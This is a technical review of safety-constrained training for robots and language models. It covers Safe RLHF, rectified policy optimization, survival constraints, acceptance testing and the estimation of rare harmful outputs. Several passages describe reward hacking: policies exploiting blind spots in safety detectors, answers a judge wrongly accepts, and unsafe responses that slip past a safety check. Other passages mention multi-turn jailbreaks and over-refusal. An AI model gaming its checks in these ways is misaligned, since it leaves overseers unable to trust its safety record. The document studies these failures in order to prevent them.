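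The theory of Mestres and colleagues covers survival directly, yet theirs is the method that stalled, possibly because of the condition it places on updates. When the survival probability $S$ is below the target $1-\delta$, an update that satisfies this condition exists only if $\|\nabla S\|^2\ge2\alpha\beta(1-\delta-S)$. With their humanoid settings and a target of 95 per cent, the survival gradient of a policy that nearly always fails must have a length of at least 0.006. Below that, the algorithm drops the reward gradient and takes a step of $\nabla S/\beta$, which is close to zero, so the agent learns neither the task nor safety. A multiplier method would at least continue to learn the task. To use a survival constraint with this algorithm, an engineer could train on cumulative cost first and switch once the agent stays safe throughout a fair share of episodes.

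## Safety constraints in training language models

Engineers can train a language model with the same policy gradient methods they use for robots. The model is the policy and the prompt is the starting state. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word, and the next state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation this way, as does *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), which adds cost limits to make the problem a constrained Markov decision process.

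In most safety training, a separate model scores only the complete response. Peng and colleagues assign that score to the last token. Without a discount, every token then has the same reward-to-go, apart from a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The whole response is in effect one action, so there are no later actions whose credit an early violation could change. If a harmful response has a cost of 1 and a harmless one has a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of harm, so expected cost and survival probability have the same gradient up to sign. The gradients differ when costs are graded or when the model acts over several turns.

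### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) adds a safety constraint to this method. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. Annotators therefore ranked responses on each quality separately, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

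These labels trained a reward model $R(x,y)$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C(x,y)$ for harm, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. A positive cost means harmful and a negative cost means harmless. The original aim was a limit on every response:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le0\ \text{for every prompt and response}.$$

Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

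$$\mathbb E[C(x,y)]+d\le0,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. An adjustable multiplier enforces it. They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and before the second and third rounds researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harm. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original.

### Safety compensation

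Suppose the model's responses to three prompts have costs of $-5$, $-5$ and $+6$. The average cost is about $-1.3$, so the model meets an average cost limit of zero, although one of the three responses is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this problem safety compensation.

This problem is worse than the earlier one of a robot that concentrates its collisions in a few deliveries, because a harmless response has a negative cost and offsets harm elsewhere. A clean delivery has a cost of zero, so it can leave budget unused but can't add to it. Lowering the cost of one harmless response from $-5$ to $-11$ improves the average as much as lowering the cost of the harmful one from 6 to 0. Training can therefore meet the limit by making refusals more emphatic.

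A model can meet a limit on average cost even if many of its responses are harmful. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) reports results for a model trained under a limit of zero and tested on 2,000 prompts, with five responses to each. The average cost was $-0.58$, which meets the limit, but the standard deviation was 16.70. If the costs were normally distributed, about 49 per cent of the responses would have a cost above zero and so count as harmful.

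### Rectified policy optimization

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), penalises only the positive part of each cost:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big],$$

together with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the example, the positive parts are 0, 0 and 6, with an average of 2. Nothing the model does on the first two prompts can reduce that number. The weight $\lambda$ rises whenever a batch contains harmful responses and never falls, though the program caps it. Without a cap, the problem would be equivalent to the limit on every response that Dai and colleagues had started from.

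The penalty still reflects severity. A response with a cost of 6 counts six times as much as one with a cost of 1, whereas the two would count equally under survival probability.

The algorithm splits each batch into harmless and harmful responses. Harmless responses contribute only their reward gradient. For harmful ones, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost term from the reward term and divides the result by $1+\lambda$, so at $\lambda=9$ the reward for a harmful response has a tenth of its normal weight.

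The split also changes the baseline's effect. The program subtracts a critic's predicted cost only for harmful responses, so the baseline's contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. If the critic predicts $-5$ and a harmful response costs 6, the weight is 11 instead of 6. The additional 5 applies to every harmful response to that prompt, regardless of severity, so on average it adds a gradient that lowers the probability of harm. For a single response, this is the survival gradient. The effect reverses where the critic already predicts harm. If it predicts 8 and the response costs 6, the cost term makes that response more likely.

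Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The table shows the share of harmless responses according to the cost model and GPT-4. The two evaluations used different mixes of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmless (cost model) | Average cost | Change in helpfulness | Harmless (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 43.99% | 6.24 | – | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | −12.50 | −0.71 | 51.16% |
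| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | −13.85 | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning only | 41.59% | 7.51 | – | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | −6.92 | −1.20 | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.46% | −12.43 | +0.16 | 68.60% |

On Llama, Safe RLHF brought the average cost far below zero, but 23 per cent of responses remained harmful, an example of safety compensation in a trained model. RePO reduced the harmful share to under 9 per cent. These figures come from the same cost model that guided training, so GPT-4's lower figures are probably more reliable, and they also favour RePO.

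RePO's weight on safety never falls, while the multiplier in Safe RLHF can drop as soon as the average meets the safety constraint. Some of RePO's advantage over Safe RLHF may therefore come from that heavier weight, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the positive part alone.

### The case for keeping the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend a limit on the average. Enforcing safety on each sample, they argue, would require a worst-case limit over every possible response, and training would become brittle because it would chase the largest violation. Their objective takes the positive part after averaging instead of before:

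$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E[R]-\lambda\max\big(\mathbb E[C]-d,\,0\big).$$

For costs of $-5$, $-5$ and $+6$ and $d=0$, this penalty is zero, while RePO's is $2\lambda$.

The objection applies to a literal limit on every response, but less to RePO, which averages the positive parts of the costs. A single response with a cost of 20 in a batch of 1,000 adds only 0.02 to that average.

Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model, and this change has much of the same effect as RePO's penalty. Their cost comes from a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels and lies between 0 and 1, so a harmless response can no longer have a large negative cost. Costs of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 average 0.35, which would exceed a limit of 0.1. If the classifier always returned 0 or 1, the average would be the share of harmful responses, and the limit would be a survival constraint on one-response episodes.

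They had other reasons for replacing the cost model of Dai and colleagues, which learns partly from ranking pairs of responses. The ranking pushes one response in each pair toward a higher cost, even when both are harmless. Five responses yield ten pairs but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. The old model also reacted to keywords. In one example, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. The old model scored this harmless response 0.80 and classed it as unsafe, while the new classifier scored it 0.05. The new classifier agreed with human safety judgments about 92 per cent of the time, and human evaluators preferred the trained model in about 60 per cent of comparisons.

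The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed weight $\lambda$. According to the theorem, if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, then $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\epsilon$ of the limit. But the penalty can be as large as the reward gained by breaking the limit, which can reach $2R_{\max}$, so the correct bound is $\lambda\ge 2R_{\max}/\epsilon$. With $R_{\max}=10$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the weight must be at least 2,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and don't calculate $R_{\max}$, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

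### Confidence bounds and whole distributions

A model's average cost on a sample can fall below the safety limit by chance, even when its true average cost is above it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF to guard against this. HC-RLHF sets part of the data aside, trains the model under a pessimistic version of the limit, and then uses the held-out data to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above the safety limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

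The guarantee still applies to the average cost, so more test data makes the estimate more certain but doesn't stop safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. The earlier model had an average cost of $-0.58$ and a standard deviation of 16.70. With 1,000 independent test responses, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.29, so the model fails a limit of zero. With 10,000, the bound is about $-0.31$ and the model passes, even if nearly half its responses are harmful.

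Some of the same researchers then turned to the full distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It sorts the costs of the new model and of a reference model, then compares them quantile by quantile. Ideally the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. Since that is hard to enforce, RAD requires the total improvement to reach a threshold $\kappa$:

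$$\int_0^1\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)^+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$. The gradient is of the REINFORCE type.

The formula counts only improvements, so it doesn't ensure dominance. Suppose the reference costs are $-5$, $-5$ and 6 and the new ones are $-9$, $-9$ and 8. The improvements are 4, 4 and 0, an average of about 2.7, even though the one harmful response has become worse. RAD can correct this by weighting the quantiles. Equal weights correspond to the mean, while putting all the weight on the highest costs corresponds to CVaR. With all the weight on the top third, the improvement in this example is zero. In experiments, models trained with RAD gave more harmless responses than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, and their helpfulness was competitive.

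*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits the share of failures directly, but at a different stage, when a company fine-tunes an already safe model on new data and may make it less safe. The constraint allows at most a fraction $\alpha$ of safety examples to deteriorate by more than $\tau$, measured by how much less likely the model has become to give the recorded safe response. Each example works like a one-response episode, so this is close to a survival constraint. But the responses are fixed in advance rather than sampled from the model, so training needs no policy gradient.

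A yes-or-no count has no useful derivative here, so they replace it with a ramp that is never smaller. If $\Delta$ is the deterioration on one example, the constraint becomes

$$\text{average of }\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta-\tau),\,0\big)\;\le\;\alpha.$$

The main experiments use $\tau=0.1$, $\beta=10$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The ramp is then $10\max(\Delta,0)$, so the constraint caps the average positive part of the deterioration at 0.005. RePO penalises this same quantity instead of capping it. The training update resembles the filter that Mestres and colleagues used for robots. The method outperformed seven other defences on three models, even when half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

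### Constraints without retraining

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so some methods apply the constraint while the model is answering. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that generates several responses to a prompt and chooses the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ is the cost. The method finds $\lambda$ by binary search on a small set of prompts, which works because raising $\lambda$ never raises the expected cost of the optimal policy. The results approached those of fine-tuned models.

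This again limits the average cost, and compensation between prompts now affects which response the user gets. Suppose one candidate has a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, and another has a reward of 5 and a cost of $-2$. With $\lambda=0.5$, their scores are 6.5 and 6, so the user gets the harmful response. The search can produce a $\lambda$ this low if responses to other prompts are harmless enough.

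*SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) avoids this trade-off by multiplying safety by quality. Its agent adjusts a dialogue model's prompt and receives this product as its reward, or zero if any critical safety measure falls below a threshold such as 0.8. This product combines different measures of a response, whereas the product in survival probability runs over different moments in time.

### Credit across turns and tool calls

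In a conversation or a task with tools, a model can violate a safety constraint halfway through and still have to act afterward. Attackers exploit this by spreading a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. *TRACE* (2026) cites two benchmarks, SafeDialBench and MultiBreak, as confirming that a conversation can be unsafe even when each turn is safe.

Many methods use additive costs. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains web search agents with a score for the final answer, a reward for each safe query, and a penalty for each unsafe one, scaled by its position. Because these terms are added, an unsafe first query doesn't change what the agent gains by making the next one safe. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) also gives credit for single turns and for the whole session. It treats breaches of a company's dialogue rules as costs and adjusts the multiplier on those costs with a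 PID controller.

Other methods score only the complete run. They often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several runs from the same prompt, compares each run's score with the group average, and gives every action in a run the same weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds cost constraints to GRPO with multipliers. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies this constrained version to simulated clinical decisions, with limits on safety violations and on the cost of diagnostic tests.

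When a training method weights every turn by the score of the whole run, an early violation lowers the weight on all later turns, including the good ones. If the score adds up costs across turns, this effect is almost entirely noise, even though it resembles the survival gradient. The early cost averages out over many runs, as past rewards do, apart from some distortion when the method rescales scores within a group. An early violation changes the expected credit for later turns only if the score combines turns in some way other than adding them.

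Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, do combine them differently. They train models that handle images and text against an automated attacker that adapts to each response. If $r_t$ is the score of turn $t$, between 0 and 1, the score of a conversation is

$$w\,\min_t r_t+(1-w)\,\operatorname{mean}_t r_t.$$

In a five-turn conversation with $w=0.5$, suppose four turns score 0.9 and the model can raise the last from 0.5 to 0.9. This increases the minimum by 0.4 and the mean by 0.08, so the conversation's score rises by 0.24. If one of the earlier turns had scored 0.1, the minimum would stay at 0.1 and the same improvement would add only 0.04. The early failure therefore removes five sixths of the gain from improving the last turn. A sum would leave that gain unchanged, while survival probability would reduce it to zero.

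If $w=1$ and each turn scored 1 when safe and 0 when unsafe, the minimum would equal the survival indicator $Z$, and the update would be SPG-REINFORCE with the group average as a baseline. But Hu and colleagues also score turns for usefulness and faithfulness, so a harmless but useless turn can lower the minimum. The full training process raised the multi-turn safety score of the larger of their two models from 24.66 to 64.89, though part of that gain comes from earlier supervised training on safe conversations.

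*Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a model for business tasks and applies a stricter rule in one part of the model's training. The agent gets a request that needs a tool it doesn't have. If it makes a premature call that changes the state of the system, its reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward can include credit for using the tool correctly once it becomes available. A premature call cancels the credit for a good recovery, as it would if the reward were a product of the two terms. But the program trains only the turn where the tool is missing, so the later turn gets no gradient of its own.

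*COMPASS* (2026) also focuses on first errors. It trains search agents on pairs of safe and unsafe actions, following earlier evidence that correcting an error where it first occurs works best.

### The missing survival gradient

None of these methods both sets a minimum probability that a whole conversation or task is free of violations and follows the gradient of that probability, and no other published training method for language models appears to do so. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) enforces a strict limit on every run, but its language model application limits the number of tokens, not harm.

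*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail with an objective close to the survival objective. The guardrail measures the distance to failure at each step, such as how far a shopping agent leaves the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, and takes the smallest distance over the whole run. This minimum is negative exactly when the run contains a failure. Pandya and colleagues train a second policy to maximize the minimum, using Q-learning, which learns the value of actions. This policy replaces the agent's action when the predicted minimum drops too low, and the original agent is left unchanged. They train a recovery policy because refusing can itself be dangerous, for example when a car is already heading for an obstacle.

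A comparison in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) may come closest to a survival gradient. The comparison tests the paper's own method, MOSAIC, which trains tool-using agents that can end a task at any point by refusing it. In the comparison, another language model labelled each full run "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Training on that label with GRPO raises the probability of an appropriate run. This would be survival training if the label depended only on whether the run contained a violation, but the judge also considered whether the agent's behaviour suited the task.

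The yes-or-no label did worse on most safety measures than MOSAIC's usual score, for which the judge compares runs in pairs. Agarwal and colleagues sample four runs per task. When all four receive the same label, each label equals the group average and the task contributes no gradient. An agent that fails in 1 per cent of runs would produce four clean runs about 96 per cent of the time, so few tasks would contribute to its training. With pairwise comparison, the judge can still rank four clean runs, or four failed ones. An agent trained this way can therefore benefit from limiting the damage after a violation, if the judge prefers runs in which it does.

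The full method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a test of malicious requests from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4, which already refused often, mainly began to refuse fewer harmless tasks, but it also became somewhat less safe.

Survival training would be easy to add to such a system, because the program only has to score each run 1 or 0 for safety. It would also bring back the problem of what happens after a violation. A language model's input usually includes a transcript of its earlier actions, so it already contains the failure flag. An agent that had already leaked one customer's records would then have no safety incentive to protect the next customer's.

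## Testing whether the trained policy is safe enough

Whoever decides whether to deploy a policy needs to test it separately, with the policy frozen. Training logs are a poor basis for the decision because they mix episodes from many versions of the policy and rely on the same violation detector used to train it. Before the first test episode, the person deciding should fix the test conditions, the episode length, the definition of a violation, the number of episodes and the number of failures that will mean rejection.

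Test episodes should run to full length even after a violation. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes methods that end the episode once its cost passes the limit. Some of them have an average cost of exactly 25.00, which is the limit, because of this stopping rule. A tester can't tell from that average what the agent would have done if the episode had continued.

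### What to record

Researchers usually report the average return and the average cost per episode, as *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) does for eight simulated robot tasks. The four invented delivery policies below can't be distinguished by those averages, because they all average 0.05 violations and a return of 95.

| Policy | Clean episodes | Typical step of first violation (of 500) | Violations after the first, per failed episode | Return, clean episodes | Return, failed episodes |
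|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Evenly spread | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| B | 99.8% | Evenly spread | 24 | 95 | 95 |
| C | 95% | 490 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| D | 95% | Evenly spread | 0 | 90 | 190 |

Policy B fails far less often than A, but its failures last 25 steps instead of one. Testers need a baseline to judge those later violations, since a robot that has just hit someone is in a harder position than one on an empty pavement. In a simulator, they can restart from the moment of the first violation and let a simple stopping rule control the robot. If this leads to far fewer further violations than B's own actions do, B has probably learned to neglect safety after a failure.

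To estimate the hazard in each block of 50 steps, the tester divides the number of first violations in that block by the number of episodes still clean when it began. Policy A's hazard is roughly constant, so a delivery twice as long would stay clean about 90 per cent of the time. Policy C's hazard is concentrated at the end. A longer route may be no more dangerous if the violations are caused by conditions at the customer's doorstep, but it could be much more dangerous if they are caused by a draining battery.

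Policy D collects twice as much reward in episodes where it fails, so it may have learned to fail because failing brings more reward. The dangerous routes could also yield more reward whether or not it fails, so the tester should compare episodes with and without failures on the same route.

### How many episodes are enough

If the true failure probability is $p$, then $n$ independent episodes are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

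$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

Showing 99.9 per cent survival therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had the side effect, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

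A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it also rejects many policies that meet the requirement. Allowing a few failures makes the test longer but less likely to reject such policies. Passing the test in any row below establishes 99.9 per cent survival with about 95 per cent confidence.

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing if true survival is 99.95% | Chance of passing if true survival is 99.99% |
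|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | Over 99% |

The tester has to choose the row in advance, because adding episodes after a failure gives a bad policy extra chances to pass. Testing many saved policies also makes it more likely that a bad one passes. A policy that fails in 0.1 per cent of episodes passes the zero-failure test 5 per cent of the time, so if the tester tries 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The tester should choose a candidate using one set of episodes and test it on a fresh set.

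A clean record is weaker evidence about the average number of violations, since a single failure could last for hundreds of steps.

Even 99.9 per cent survival per delivery is modest for a fleet of robots, because the chance of no failure in 1,000 deliveries is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires a failure probability of about 0.005 per cent per delivery, and demonstrating that rate takes about 58,000 clean test episodes. That is roughly 58 clean episodes per delivery, and the ratio is the same for any number of deliveries. These figures assume that test episodes are independent and resemble real deliveries, so 58,000 clean runs in dry weather provide little evidence about safety in snow.

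### Comparing methods at equal safety

Choosing between training methods is a different problem, because a less safe policy can often earn more reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), one method had the highest return on a navigation task, 24.26, but its average cost was 26.97 against a limit of 20. The paper's own method earned 23.41 at a cost of 18.50. The first method may have earned the extra 0.85 points simply by exceeding the limit.

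*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) deals with this by adjusting each method's safety threshold until all are about equally safe before comparing returns. A comparison at one level of safety can still be uninformative. Every method in the preference-based study had returns close to zero on two harder tasks with the limit of 20. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore tests each method at several limits.

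If reward and safety are combined into one score, the ranking of methods depends on the weights. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) first identifies the methods that no other method beats on both reward and violations, then shows how their ranking changes with the weight on each. In the results of Tomilin and colleagues, the weights could determine which of two methods ranks higher. Over 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O had the highest return within the cost limit eight times but broke the limit seven times. PPO with a multiplier did so twice and broke the limit once.

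Tuning can change the ranking too. On a block-pushing task, three methods had returns between 25 and 34, lower than another method's. Lowering one ordinary PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their returns to about 81 and put them ahead of it. Final results also leave out the harm done during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked the training of four methods on a humanoid task with a speed limit. Three of them exceeded the cost limit during training, though all four met it at the end.

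### Why a few random seeds mislead

The same method can produce a safe policy from one random seed and a dangerous one from another, as the CarGoal1 and HalfCheetah results suggested. The average across seeds may then describe none of the policies, so anyone deploying one policy has to test that policy. Training with more seeds shows how reliable the method is, but it can't replace test episodes with the deployed policy.

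Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with up to 20 seeds and measured the uncertainty in the average score. The 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, and an engineer who stopped at three would have underestimated the uncertainty.

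They chose ten seeds for their main results. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that confidence intervals computed by resampling the results were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds per method and task.

Even a narrow interval around the mean does not show how individual policies perform. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that covers most runs. The calculation resembles the rule of three. Since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05, an engineer who trains 59 policies can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of future runs will do no worse than the worst of the 59.

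### When the violation detector is wrong

Suppose a delivery robot has a contact sensor only on its front bumper, so training penalises it for driving forward into people but not for reversing into them. A policy that often reverses into people can then have a perfect safety record, both in training and in a test that uses the same sensor. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because reversing into people doesn't reduce the reward.

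Training also lowers the share of failures that a good detector catches. Suppose an untrained policy fails in 10 per cent of episodes and the detector catches 99 per cent of those failures. If training eliminates every failure the detector catches and leaves the rest, the policy still fails in 0.1 per cent of episodes, and the detector catches none of these failures. A detector's accuracy on old violations therefore doesn't show how accurate it will be on the trained policy.

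*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the same problem in language models trained with automatic answer checkers. A checker's systematic error becomes a problem if the policy can reach the outputs that trigger it. In one study the paper covers, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs after the policy found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Empty outputs made up 88 per cent of these false positives.

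A system can exploit a flawed safety check even without further training. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that generate many candidate responses and return the highest-scoring one that passes a learned safety check. It defines safety hacking as returning an unsafe response that passes the check. If on average one in 1,000 accepted candidates is unsafe, and unsafe candidates always score higher than safe ones, picking the best of 1,000 accepted candidates returns an unsafe response about 63 per cent of the time.

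The remedy is to check many episodes with a method that training never used, such as separate cameras or human reviewers. If reviewers watch 300 randomly chosen "clean" episodes and find no violation, they can conclude only, by the rule of three, that the detector missed violations in fewer than 1 per cent of such episodes. To support a claim of 99.9 per cent survival, they would need to review about 3,000 episodes, as many as in the original test.

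### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to measure with any practical number of ordinary test episodes. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the observed failure rate will almost always be zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. This difference matters for language models because they answer so many queries.

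Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output, even if it never does so in the test. Let $p_n$ be the probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They fit a straight line to the ten most dangerous prompts,

$$-\log(-\log p_n)=a\log n+b,$$

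and extend it to larger $n$. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is $10^{-4.5}$, and for one in 100,000 it is about $10^{-3.4}$.

They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the share was 72 per cent, and 34 per cent of forecasts were too low. They also forecast the probability of at least one harmful output over a whole deployment, which is one minus its survival probability. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 prompts. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific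 harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not hold if attackers change theirs.

Estimating the probability of any harmful answer requires sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, drawing samples from an unsafe version of the model created by shifting its internal activations. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

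They also showed that testing one response per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 random samples. Rewording a request could have an even larger effect. For one request to Phi-4, an ordinary paraphrase raised the estimated probability of harm from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. A fixed list of test prompts can therefore badly understate the risk. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge makes mistakes and that a capable misaligned model could evade it.

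*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event. For events rarer than one in ten million, it used over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95 per cent of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. The tests used small models and mostly simple events, such as the appearance of a particular token, because their true probabilities can be computed. If the altered model rarely produces one kind of failure, the estimate can be far too low without the usual diagnostics showing a problem. A high estimate is good grounds for rejecting a policy, but a low estimate is weaker evidence for accepting it than the same bound obtained by ordinary sampling of episodes with no failures.

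*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model rather than an altered one. The method pauses the model partway through writing many responses, copies the partial responses that look most likely to end badly, and drops some of the others. Suppose two of 1,000 partial responses look dangerous, each with a weight of 0.001. The method might replace them with 500 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.000004. If ten of those copies end in a harmful response, they add 0.00004 to the estimated probability of harm.

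The estimate is correct on average, but single runs vary widely. For one story prompt with a true probability of about 12.4 in a million, a version guided by the model's internal activations averaged 12.9 in a million over 40 runs, with a standard deviation of 20, so it was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A clearer advantage is that the tester can reuse the samples if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues broadened the definition for another prompt, three such versions gave estimates within about 2 per cent of the reference value, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58 per cent too low. The technique comes from physical simulation, so it should also suit robot simulators that can save and copy a state.

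The best estimator also depends on which errors do more damage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on small transformers, using a score that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The paper's own method beat the strongest earlier one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third when the penalties were roughly equal. The earlier method could score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. In an acceptance test, an underestimate can put a dangerous robot on the pavement, while an overestimate usually means more testing or training, so a tester should generally prefer the method that tends to overestimate.
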